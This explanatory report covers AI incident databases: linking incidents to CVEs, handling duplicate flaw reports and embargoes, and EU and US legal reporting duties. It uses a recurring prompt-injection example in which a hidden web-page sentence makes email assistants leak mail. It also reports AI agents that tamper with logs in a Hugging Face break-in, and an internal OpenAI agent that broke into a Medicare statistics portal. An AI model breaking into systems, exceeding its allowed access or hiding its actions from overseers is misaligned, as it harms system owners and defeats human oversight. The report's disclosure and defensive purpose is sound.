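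But a supplier may not want to reveal whose model it uses, and a list for a hosted product goes out of date whenever the company changes a component. Sharing a component also doesn't prove that two products share a vulnerability. One assistant may be able to send email after reading a web page, while another built on the same model can't. A match in a bill of materials is a good reason to test a product, but it justifies at most a "possibly related" link.

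### When the other record changes

When a CVE ID turns out to be a duplicate, the CVE Program keeps its record on the list, marks it as rejected and can name the IDs to use instead. For example, CVE-2025-0919 was an accidental duplicate, and its rejection notice lists CVE-2025-0818 as the ID to use.

Copies of the record can obscure the fact that the number no longer refers to a live vulnerability. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-0919* reproduces the notice but also advises readers to apply the supplier's patches when they become available. An AI database should therefore check CVE IDs against the CVE list itself.

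The right response depends on why the record changed:

- If two CVE IDs merge, software can redirect the link to the surviving ID.
- If one ID splits into several, an editor has to work out which of the new ones the incident involved. Software shouldn't link the incident to all of them.
- If the CVE Program rejects an ID because the flaw wasn't a vulnerability, the editor should keep the link and mark it as rejected. The incident still happened, and readers may search for the old number.

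The *Open Source Vulnerability format* (OSV) allows a duplicate entry to contain little more than its own ID and an alias for the main entry. AI incident databases could likewise keep a short entry that redirects readers to the main one, since deleting a duplicate would break every link to it.

Corrections can also make a link wrong even though both records still exist. Jacobs would require each link to show when someone made or last checked it. A program could then find every link that is older than the latest changes to both records and send it to an editor. He would also allow, but not require, a reason for the link and supporting evidence. Both should be compulsory for AI incidents, since a link may imply that a particular company's product hurt someone.

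Web pages disappear as well. MITRE's reference maps include advisories from the security company @stake that are no longer collected on one site, because Symantec bought the company. The NVD takes its references from the CVE list and doesn't control them, so users can't rely on it to repair dead links. The CVE Program has been testing an archive that keeps a copy of every page its records cite. The operators of an AI incident database would need to be more careful with such an archive, because it could keep a victim's private details after the publisher has removed them.

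### Links that could expose a victim

A link between records can identify an organisation that MITRE's scheme keeps anonymous. If an anonymous hospital incident links to a CVE in a radiology tool with four customers, readers can narrow the victim down to four hospitals. The month and country of the incident may narrow it down to one. A "same issue" link to a news story would identify the victim immediately.

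MITRE should keep such links in its private records and decide separately whether to share each one. STIX makes this practical because a relationship is its own object and can have its own sharing restrictions, so members could receive the incident without the link. Once several organisations have reported attacks through the same vulnerability, MITRE could publish a total, such as "at least five incidents", without linking to any of them. MITRE should wait longer to publish a total if the product has few customers. Users of the product would still learn from the total that the danger is real.

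A link to a vulnerability that is still under embargo can also reveal too much, so it should stay private until publication.

### A minimal link record

No existing standard covers links between AI incidents and vulnerabilities, so the record below is a proposal. It takes the date, reason and evidence from Jacobs's draft, and adds the incident types, the system as people observed it, and fields for status and visibility. The example connects one of JFrog's CVEs to the Hugging Face break-in:

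| Field | Example value |
|---|---|
| From | CVE Program: CVE-2026-65923 |
| Type | Possibly exploited in |
| To | AI Incident Database: 1604 |
| System and dates observed | Artifactory at OpenAI, July 2026; version unknown |
| Reason | The CVE Record credits a person at OpenAI; no company has confirmed that the agents used this bug |
| Evidence | JFrog's CVE Record; OpenAI's August technical report |
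| Added by | An editor at the AI Incident Database |
| Last checked | 5 December 2026 |
| Status | Current |
| Visibility | Public |

An Artifactory customer who found this link would learn that the bug may have been used in a serious attack, a possibility that neither linked record mentions. If JFrog or OpenAI confirmed the connection, the editor would change the link's type to "exploited in", add the new evidence and update the date. If they ruled it out, the editor would change the type to "not exploited in" instead of deleting the link, so that the next person to suspect a connection could see that someone had already checked.

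## Telling a reporter that a problem is already known

The researcher may not be the first person to find that a hidden sentence makes an AI assistant forward email. She would want to know that before spending days documenting the flaw, and the organisations that receive her report don't want to investigate it twice. But telling her that a problem is already known can reveal a vulnerability that the supplier hasn't fixed yet.

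### Four cases that look alike

Suppose she sends her report through FLARE-AI and then emails the same file to one of the companies. That company now has the same report twice. A student who has never heard of her finds the same trick in the same assistant, which is an independent rediscovery. Someone else finds that the trick also works on a fourth company's assistant, which is a variant. A thief then uses it to read a lawyer's email, which is a new incident with a known cause.

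| Case | What it is worth to the recipient | What the recipient should do |
|---|---|---|
| Same report sent twice | Very little, though it may show who else has the report | Merge the copies |
| Independent rediscovery | Evidence that attackers could find the flaw too, and perhaps better test results | Add it to the case and reconsider the embargo |
| Variant | The name of another product that needs fixing | Open a new case and link it to the old one |
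| New incident with a known cause | Evidence of real harm, and a victim who may need help | Open an incident record and deal with it first |

Repeated reports and rediscoveries are duplicates because the recipient already knew about the problem, but variants and new incidents are not. If a database closes a variant as a duplicate and an affected company never hears about it, that company's users stay exposed.

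A report labeled "duplicate" is sometimes the first report of a bug. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) examines security reports about Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. In some cases, Mozilla had opened a fuller report of a Firefox bug and marked the earlier, incomplete one as the duplicate. The study excluded these cases, along with repeat reports from the same person, to count only real rediscoveries.

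### What a rediscovery means for an embargo

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. If two people have found it separately, a third may have found it and told nobody. CERT/CC's *Independent Discovery* gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. When the OpenSSL team received a second report of a vulnerability, they assumed the first report might have leaked and quickly published. CERT/CC thinks a more coordinated response might have made more fixes available on the day of publication.

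CERT/CC recommends deciding case by case whether to tell a reporter that a problem is already known, partly because the second report may not be independent. Bug bounties can encourage people to share a finding with friends so that several people can claim a reward. A coordinator should therefore ask the second reporter how and when they found the flaw, and whether anyone told them about it.

In browser data from before AI tools became good at finding bugs, Atefi and colleagues found that people rediscovered about 9% of the vulnerabilities in the released versions of each browser. Rediscoveries were most likely in the first few days after the original report, although some came much later. A coordinator should therefore watch for them most closely at the start of an embargo.

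AI tools have since made rediscovery much more common, at least in the Linux kernel. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, says the kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day (quoted in Willison, 2026). He says that most are correct, and that different people now report the same bug every day, which "never happened before". In a mailing-list discussion, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Jeremy Stanley said he was tempted to stop using embargoes for bugs found with language models. Clemens Lang replied that independent groups were reporting the same issues during embargoes, and Greg KH, another kernel maintainer, said the kernel team was getting duplicates within days.

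In the same discussion, a participant posting as ROI AI called on people to fix vulnerabilities urgently and stop talking about how they are found. Rediscoveries can help maintainers decide what to fix first, since a bug that three people found in a week probably deserves attention before a bug that only one person has found.

Willy Tarreau proposed that the kernel project tell reporters they must treat any bug they found with AI help as public, but should keep the reproducer (the code that triggers the bug) private. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes the same reasoning from the project's new documentation, so the project appears to have adopted the change.

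This rule suits a project that can often fix a bug in days. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, lets people delay releasing a finished fix by only seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. An AI company that has to retrain a model can't work that fast. The kernel evidence also concerns bugs that AI tools find in ordinary software. People who test the same chatbot probably find many of the same flaws, but there seem to be no figures on how often.

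When someone rediscovers the hidden sentence, the coordinator should contact the companies the same day. They could impose their temporary limits on the email tool sooner and then agree on an earlier publication date. The coordinator also needs to ask the student to keep the problem secret, because he never agreed to the researcher's embargo. He might refuse, and CERT/CC's *Embargoes in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that leaks become more likely the longer an embargo lasts.

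### From search to reply

The process below is a proposal for AI incident programmes. It combines existing practice with some additions.

Before filing, the reporter should search the CVE list, AVID, the AI Incident Database and the supplier's own notices for the product and the behaviour. She should also try the attack on the current version, because according to the Linux kernel's documentation, a significant share of the reports it receives are about bugs that developers have already fixed. She shouldn't paste the working attack into a public search box, since the site's operator may record it.

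Her search can't find private reports. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* gives this as one of Torvalds's objections to private handling. Reporters can't see what others have sent, so maintainers spend their time sorting duplicates and pointing people to fixes from weeks earlier.

**An incident report form should ask where else the problem has been reported.** Coordination bodies wanted FLARE-AI to ask this. The form should also ask for the date of each report and any case number or CVE ID. With a case number, two organisations can confirm in one email that they have the same report. The case number should stay private, because it may reveal that an embargoed case exists.

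Software can find matching reports by comparing report numbers, CVE IDs and the hashes of any attached files. Two reports with the same FLARE-AI number are copies of one submission, but two with the same CVE ID need checking, because one may describe the bug and the other an attack that used it.

Most AI flaws have no shared identifier, so software also has to compare the meaning of their descriptions. It can convert each report into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings, and then find the closest earlier reports. Security researchers asked Longpre and colleagues for this kind of matching because many reports might differ only slightly in their prompts or outputs, and a search for identical text would miss them.

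FLARE-AI keeps no copies of reports by default, so each recipient has to compare a new report with its own files. Recipients should run the comparison software on machines they control, because sending embargoed reports to an outside AI service would disclose them to another company.

Matching by meaning also makes predictable mistakes. The researcher's reports about three assistants would be almost identical apart from the product names, so the software would probably match them even though each company has to fix its own product. It could miss a duplicate if one person wrote "the assistant leaked my email" and another wrote "indirect prompt injection through web content". Comparing the product, the method and the effect separately would prevent some of these errors.

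**A person should decide whether a report is a duplicate.** The reviewer should compare the report with its closest few matches and ask whether a single fix would solve both problems. If the supplier has already fixed the earlier flaw, the new report may mean that the fix failed or that retraining undid it, so the case should be reopened. The reviewer also needs an "unsure" option, because two AI flaws can look the same until the supplier examines its logs.

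The recipient should reply to the reporter even if it has nothing for her to do. Whether the earlier report is public determines what the reply can safely include.

### Why a match shouldn't close a report

Suppose a programme receives 1,000 reports, of which 200 are duplicates. Its software catches 90% of the duplicates and wrongly flags 5% of the other reports:

| | Flagged as a match | Not flagged | Total |
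|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| New problems | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Even with an error rate of 5%, 40 of the 220 flagged reports, or 18%, are new problems. If the software closed every report it flagged, the programme would lose all 40. The reporters would also believe that somebody was already working on these problems, so they might not report them to anyone else.

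Those 40 reports would tend to closely resemble earlier ones, because software that compares meanings is most likely to be wrong about such reports. These include variants in other products and new attacks through known flaws, so some of the wrongly closed reports could be among the most urgent.

The share of duplicates in the example is realistic. Duplicates made up 15% of the Chromium reports and 21% of the Firefox reports that Atefi and colleagues studied. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) gives 30–40% for bug bounties. The software's error rates are assumptions, because nobody seems to have published measured rates for matching AI flaw reports.

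The same software would do worse at a programme with fewer duplicates. If only 50 of the 1,000 reports were duplicates, it would catch 45 of them and wrongly flag about 48 new problems, so more than half of its matches would be wrong. A programme can't rely on another organisation's accuracy figures without knowing what share of that organisation's reports are duplicates.

A match should therefore link the new report to the old one and leave both open until a person has compared them. If a comparison takes ten minutes and a full investigation takes two hours, checking 220 matches takes about 37 hours and avoids 360 hours of repeated investigation. The programme should also check a sample of the reports that the software didn't flag, to estimate how many duplicates it misses.

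### When the answer is a secret

Suppose a stranger with no evidence reports that a particular assistant leaks email when it reads a web page. If the programme replies "already reported", the stranger learns that the flaw probably exists and that the company may not have fixed it. They could use AI to write hundreds of plausible guesses and see which ones get that reply.

Websites have a similar problem with login pages. If a page shows "wrong password" for a real account and "no such user" for an invented one, a stranger can use the difference to find out who has an account. Websites usually solve this by showing the same message in both cases.

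An AI programme can do much the same by basing its automatic reply only on public sources. If the only match is confidential, the reporter should get the same reply as someone whose report matches nothing. The two replies should take equally long and show the same status, because an instant "duplicate" label would reveal the match even if the message didn't mention it.

"No match" can also be a dangerous answer, because it could tell a criminal with a working attack that nobody has reported it. The automatic reply should never say that a problem is new, only that a search of named public sources didn't find it.

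The programme's staff can tell a reporter more once she has shown that she knows the flaw. If her report contains a working attack, confirming that the supplier already knows about it reveals much less. A criminal who gets that confirmation might still hurry to use the attack before a fix arrives. But an honest reporter who hears nothing may assume that the supplier is ignoring the problem and publish it. That risk is usually greater, so the programme should tell her that the problem is already known.

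Whoever receives a duplicate report should not automatically show the reporter the earlier one. Bug bounty platforms differ on this. HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports* explains that an organisation can add the second reporter to the original report, who can then read its contents and all the comments the first reporter can see. An older copy of the same page describes the alternative of telling the reporter that the finding is a duplicate and giving the original report's number. Cantina, another security platform, never discloses the original finding, according to Rao's *My finding was marked Duplicate and I disagree*.

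HackerOne's open option is easier to trust, but it's risky for AI flaws that affect several companies because the earlier report might contain a more reliable version of the attack or name a product that the second reporter hasn't tested. Even a sequential report number can reveal roughly when somebody filed the earlier report.

Cantina's policy keeps the original report confidential, but this makes a duplicate ruling hard to appeal. A reporter who disagrees needs new proof, such as a different root cause, a different attack path or technical detail missing from the original, and she can't easily show that her report differs from one she isn't allowed to read. An AI programme could instead have a second reviewer compare the two reports and tell her which parts of her own report matched the original.

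It could also ask every reporter at the start whether it may show their report to later finders once the embargo ends. The kernel team keeps reports confidential permanently unless the reporter allows publication, so without that permission a later finder may never be able to check the decision.

Programmes face the same problem when they ask each other about private cases. They might exchange hashes of their case details instead of the details, but hashes match only if the text is identical. Anyone who obtained the hashes could also hash likely product names and look for matches. Having one named analyst ask another directly is slower but safer.

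### What each reply should say

No standard wording exists for these replies, so the drafts below are proposals. A programme would fill in the parts in brackets.

If the match is public:

> Your report appears to describe the same problem as [record number and link], published on [date]. We have linked your report to that record, and a person will check the match by [date]. Please tell us if you tested a different product or version, if the problem has returned after a fix, or if it has harmed anyone. We would then treat your report as new information.

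This reply lets the reporter correct the software before anyone closes her report. It also includes the link so she can find out whether a fix exists.

If there is no public match, whether or not there is a confidential one:

> We searched [the CVE list, AVID, the AI Incident Database and our own published records] on [date and time] for [product and behaviour] and found no public record of this problem. We did not search private reports, so someone may already have reported it. A person will review your report and write to you by [date].

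If the reply names the sources searched, the reporter can see where she might still look. The time of the search matters because a supplier could publish a record an hour later. The search terms matter because a record may name only the model, so a search for other terms could miss it.

If a person has confirmed a confidential match and the reporter has supplied a working attack:

> Thank you for your evidence. The supplier already knows about this problem. We can't share other reports, but we have added your evidence to the case under your own number, [number]. Please keep the details private for now. We will write again by [date], even if nothing has changed. If you plan to publish, or if you learn that anyone is using this attack, please tell us straight away.

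The programme should check a reporter's evidence before telling them that the problem is already known, and it should agree the wording of that notice with the supplier when the case opens. It shouldn't disclose how many people have reported the flaw, who they are or which other products are affected. If the supplier has a publication date, the coordinator can share it separately with a reporter who agrees to keep it secret.

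If the private check finds no match either, the reviewer can simply confirm that the programme has accepted the report and sent it to the supplier. The reporter needs to know that somebody is working on the problem, but not that she was the first to report it. If a reward depends on being first, the supplier can tell her whether she was when it decides on payment.

A programme also needs to limit guessing. HackerOne restricts how many reports people can submit when their reputation score falls. An AI programme could apply a similar limit to accounts that repeatedly send claims without evidence. It should exempt reports of harm, because a victim may have only a screenshot.

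### Silence, credit and rewards

The best evidence of how reporters react to these decisions comes from bug bounties. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, asked 159 bug hunters to rate 16 difficulties of the work. Slow or missing responses came first, and duplicates came fourth or fifth (the paper's text and table differ).

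The team also interviewed 24 hunters. Six linked duplicates to companies taking too long to fix bugs, and five suspected that companies might trick them to avoid paying. Four said that being added to the original report reassured them that the company wasn't lying, even if they got no money. Three said it helped to know that someone had acknowledged the bug. The sample is too small to show how common each view is, and people who use a chatbot at home may care less about rewards. But the interviews suggest that a programme can avoid much of the resentment by answering promptly and giving some proof that the report matches an earlier one.

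In *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024), duplicate reports were the second least frequently listed challenge among open-source maintainers. One maintainer thought it best to ignore duplicates, while two others acknowledged them because, they said, ignoring one made another more likely. A reporter who gets no answer may well try again through a different form, so a short reply probably saves the programme work.

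Hunters often earn nothing for duplicates, even after weeks of work. On HackerOne, a valid original report adds seven points to a hunter's reputation. A duplicate of a resolved report adds two if the hunter filed it before the original became public. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, filing a duplicate of a public report loses the hunter points. This penalty is reasonable for professionals, who should search first, but an AI programme shouldn't penalise members of the public for failing to search four databases.

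Paying only the first reporter also encourages people to file quickly and leave out details. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) points out that a later report still counts as a duplicate even if it is more detailed and more useful to the supplier. This is a particular problem for AI flaws, because a reporter who stops to run 300 attempts may lose the reward to someone who sends one screenshot.

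But paying for every duplicate would encourage the sharing that CERT/CC describes. If a company paid $1,000 for the first report and $200 for each duplicate, five friends could collect $1,800 by each sending in the same finding. The company should pay later reporters only for new evidence, such as a measured success rate, another affected version or proof that a fix doesn't work.

Most AI incident programmes don't pay, so they can be more generous with credit. When the hidden sentence becomes public, the record should name both the researcher and the student, if they agree, with the date each reported it. The fourth company's record should credit the person who found the variant. The lawyer whose email the thief read may not want to be named, so the programme should ask her before it publishes anything about her.

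## Legal reporting duties that a voluntary programme cannot replace

A company that answers every reporter and links every record can still break the law if it doesn't notify the authorities in time. If a thief uses the hidden sentence to read a lawyer's email, the assistant's maker may have 24 hours to notify a government body, and the law firm may have 72 hours to notify a different one. Adding the incident to the AI Incident Database would not meet either requirement.

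A legal reporting duty requires a particular organisation to give certain facts to a certain authority by a deadline, and the organisation may face a fine if it doesn't. The law also limits what the authority can do with the notice. Anyone can send a voluntary report to any programme at any time. The programme can promise confidentiality, but it usually can't stop a court from demanding its files.

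A voluntary report can, however, trigger a legal deadline for someone else. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer's reporting deadline runs from when it learns of an attack. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that manufacturers don't control how they find out, and that a customer complaint or a media report counts. An AI incident programme that tells a supplier about attacks on its product should therefore record when it did so and ask the supplier to confirm receipt.

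### Who must tell whom, and by when

The table lists the main EU and US reporting duties that could apply to an AI problem. ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI models.

| Law and who must report | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers | Attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product | A national CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix is available |
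| Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers | A severe incident affects a product's security | A national CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month after the 72-hour notice |
| NIS2: hospitals, power companies and other important organisations | A significant security incident | A national CSIRT or regulator | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month after the 72-hour notice |
| AI Act, Article 73: providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | A national market surveillance authority, or in some cases the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most disruptive or widespread cases |
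| AI Act, Article 55: providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | The AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53: frontier AI developers | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act: large AI developers | A safety incident | A state oversight office | 72 hours, from 2027 |
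| CIRCIA: US critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom, once the rule takes effect |

### Exploited flaws in products sold in the EU

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of its other rules take effect. The duties cover hardware and software sold in the EU, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that they continue after a manufacturer stops supporting a product.

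A manufacturer reports once, through an online platform. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains that the report goes to ENISA and the CSIRT in the manufacturer's home country. That CSIRT then forwards it to the CSIRTs of other EU countries where the product is available. It can delay forwarding the report in exceptional circumstances, for instance if wider circulation would create a security risk.

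The CSIRTs also share some of the information with the authorities that enforce the act, so incident responders may not be the only people who read what a manufacturer writes. Notifying doesn't in itself increase the manufacturer's liability. An embargo doesn't extend the deadline. If CERT/CC is coordinating the disclosure of a flaw among three AI companies and attackers start using it, each affected company has to check at once whether it must notify.

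According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide, a manufacturer must report a vulnerability only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in someone's system without permission. A flaw that the manufacturer fixes before anyone exploits it doesn't have to be reported. EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed with no known exploitation, wouldn't have needed a report.

The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include prompt injection. The duty to report doesn't depend on a CVE ID, so a supplier whose CNA has refused one may still have to report the flaw.

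AI products raise two difficulties. The act covers remote processing that a product needs to work, but a chatbot used only through a website is probably a service outside its scope. The term "malicious actor" also fits awkwardly when an AI agent breaks into a system while trying to complete an ordinary task. The system's owner is in as much danger as if someone had told the agent to attack, so the manufacturer should report the break-in until a regulator or court decides whether the term applies.

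NIS2, an EU directive, places the reporting duty on the organisation that suffers the incident. The duty covers significant incidents, which are those that cause or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable harm to others. An incident doesn't have to involve an attacker, so a hospital might have to report a faulty AI tool that shut down its booking system. Each EU country implements the directive through its own law and usually has its own reporting form.

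### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it causes. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's four qualifying outcomes: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An incident counts whether the AI system causes the outcome directly or indirectly.

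Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and medicine. If a biased hiring model has led an employer to discriminate against applicants, the model's provider may have to report this as a serious incident.

The provider normally has at most 15 days to make that report, but only two for a "widespread infringement". This includes a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in at least two EU countries besides the one where it began. A hiring tool that discriminates in three countries might meet that definition, and its provider would then have less time to report than after a death.

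The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but the European Commission's *Article 73* bars it from altering the system in a way that might affect a later study of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This gives an AI developer a good reason to keep a copy of the faulty model, with its instructions and filters, before retraining it.

Article 73's reporting duty for high-risk systems may have little effect yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since amended the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the Council adopted the changes on 29 June. They postpone the main high-risk rules, including the ones that define which systems count as high-risk, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.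 A provider could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to report on.

The largest general-purpose models have a separate duty, which took effect in August 2025. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover this duty. The act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay but sets no fixed deadline. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission published a matching form in November 2025.

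It isn't obvious which misbehaviour by an AI agent is reportable. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was, but that future incidents may not be. That is plausible, because an agent can break out of a test and get into someone's computers without causing any of the four outcomes. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

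### When another law already requires a report

Two clauses of Article 73 are meant to reduce double reporting. The first covers providers of certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. If another EU law already gives these providers an equivalent reporting duty, the AI Act requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The second clause sets the same limit for AI in medical devices.

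If a credit-scoring model that a bank built itself crashes and halts lending, the bank reports the crash under the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance. If the model unfairly rejects applicants from one ethnic group, the bank also reports this under the AI Act. A&O Shearman gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of what would still need an AI Act report.

The draft guidance treats NIS2 as equivalent too, according to Latham & Watkins. But the clause refers to the provider's duties, and the provider often isn't the organisation that NIS2 covers. Suppose a small software company sells a water utility an AI system that controls its pumps, and the system cuts off a city's supply. The utility must report under NIS2. If the software company has no equivalent duty, it would still have a full reporting duty under the AI Act on a literal reading of the clause, so the two companies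 would report the same failure to different authorities.

The Commission's final guidance could settle this. The AI Act required guidance by August 2025, but the Commission published a draft that September and doesn't appear to have finalised it since. Until it does, a provider unsure whether the clause applies would be safer sending both reports.

These clauses narrow what a company must report to AI regulators, but none of them lets a voluntary report replace a legally required one.

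### The EU's single entry point

The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws proposed in November 2025, would have companies report many kinds of incident through a "single entry point" run by ENISA. The entry point would take notices required under NIS2, the financial rules and the EU's data protection law (GDPR), among others, but not reports of serious incidents under the AI Act. The package would also extend the deadline for reporting a personal data breach from 72 to 96 hours, and would require a report only if the breach was likely to put people at high risk.

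This package is separate from the AI amendments that the Council adopted in June, although both have "Digital Omnibus" in their names. The package isn't law yet, so the current deadlines still apply.

Member states have resisted parts of the plan. In February 2026 the Commission and ENISA offered them a formal role in designing and overseeing the platform (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform*). Germany said in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026) that it had agreed a common position with France, Italy and the Netherlands. One counter-proposal among the Council's papers would have reduced the platform to an ENISA website with information and links to national forms.

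By June, the member states were discussing a national entry point, according to a Council of the EU agenda (2026). The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October. Talks with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

The dispute is mostly about who receives a report first. Whoever that is, a company would save time if the forms contained the same questions. But if every country keeps its own form, a supplier whose product fails in six countries may still have to learn six systems.

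### The United States in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are loss of control of a model and tampering with or theft of its weights, when either causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

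The fourth kind is the most unusual because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. Agents that tamper with logs, as some did in the Hugging Face case, might qualify, but the developer would first have to decide how much the behaviour added to the risk of catastrophe. The state can withhold these reports from public records requests and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. SB 53 also lets the state accept compliance with a suitable federal standard instead, but it doesn't treat a report to a private database as equivalent.

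New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives AI developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its duties are due to start on 1 January 2027, so developers should already know who would send the notice.

The main federal duty isn't in force either. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but the law needs a detailed rule from CISA, which missed its October 2025 deadline. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA, although other laws require some companies to notify regulators, investors or customers.

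Under CIRCIA's own equivalence clause, an organisation can avoid a second report if it gives another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar timetable and that agency has an agreement with CISA to pass it on. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule around existing requirements. The final text has not yet appeared, so nobody outside government can check this.

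The 2015 law that protects voluntary sharing, including through Gold Eagle, is in a weaker position because a stopgap has extended it only to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wouldn't accept a long renewal without a provision on speech.

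A spending bill introduced in the House on 8 December would briefly extend the law again. The law has already lapsed a handful of times in two years (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Companies' lawyers are unlikely to approve a long-term sharing arrangement when the law could lapse again.

Even a permanent renewal of the law would do little for most AI incident programmes. It protects the sharing of defensive measures and cyber threat indicators, such as details of an attack or a vulnerability. A company's account of how its hiring model had treated women would be neither. CISA can protect some voluntary reports from disclosure under a separate programme for critical infrastructure information, but that wouldn't obviously help this company either. McGregor would still have difficulty getting companies to describe their own failures.

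### Counting the notices for one flaw

Suppose a company with its main office in Ireland makes an email assistant and sells it across the EU as a desktop program. The assistant runs on the company's own general-purpose model, which is large enough to count as a systemic risk. Attackers use the hidden sentence to read staff email at a French hospital, including patients' medical details.

| Notice | Sender | Recipient | Does the law require it? |
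|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability, Cyber Resilience Act | Supplier | Irish CSIRT and ENISA | Yes |
| Warning to users, Cyber Resilience Act | Supplier | The hospital and other affected customers | Yes |
| Significant incident, NIS2 | Hospital | French cybersecurity authority | Probably |
| Personal data breach, GDPR | Hospital | French data protection authority | Yes |
| Warning to patients, GDPR | Hospital | The patients | Yes, if the risk to them is high |
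| Serious incident, AI Act, Article 55 | Supplier | AI Office | Arguably, as a breach of fundamental rights |
| Serious incident, AI Act, Article 73 | Supplier | Market surveillance authority | No, because an ordinary email assistant isn't high-risk |

Up to four of these notices go to authorities and two go to the people affected. The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 each require reporting in three stages, so the four notices to authorities take at least eight submissions (3 + 3 + 1 + 1).

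The Cyber Resilience Act's platform already saves the supplier from writing to every national CSIRT. The hospital's NIS2 and GDPR notices could easily share a form, because the same organisation is describing the same event. The single entry point would allow them to do so. The supplier's two notices to authorities could share a second form, with extra questions about the model for the AI Office.

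Combining the supplier's and the hospital's reports into one would be a mistake. The supplier knows which versions are vulnerable and when a fix will be ready, while the hospital knows whose email the attackers read. If either had to complete the whole form, it would spend the first day waiting for the other. Putting the same CVE ID on both forms would be better, because the authorities could then match them. The supplier's CNA can reserve an ID before anything is public.

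An AI incident programme could still save both organisations some work, because they could copy the product, dates, method and evidence of exploitation from its report into their notices. The programme should state on its form that sending it a report doesn't satisfy any legal duty. Otherwise a small company may believe it has told the government.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to another, Services Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

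The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in November, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline they reveal, in Australian time:

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally | 54 |
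| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies learn of it | 92 |

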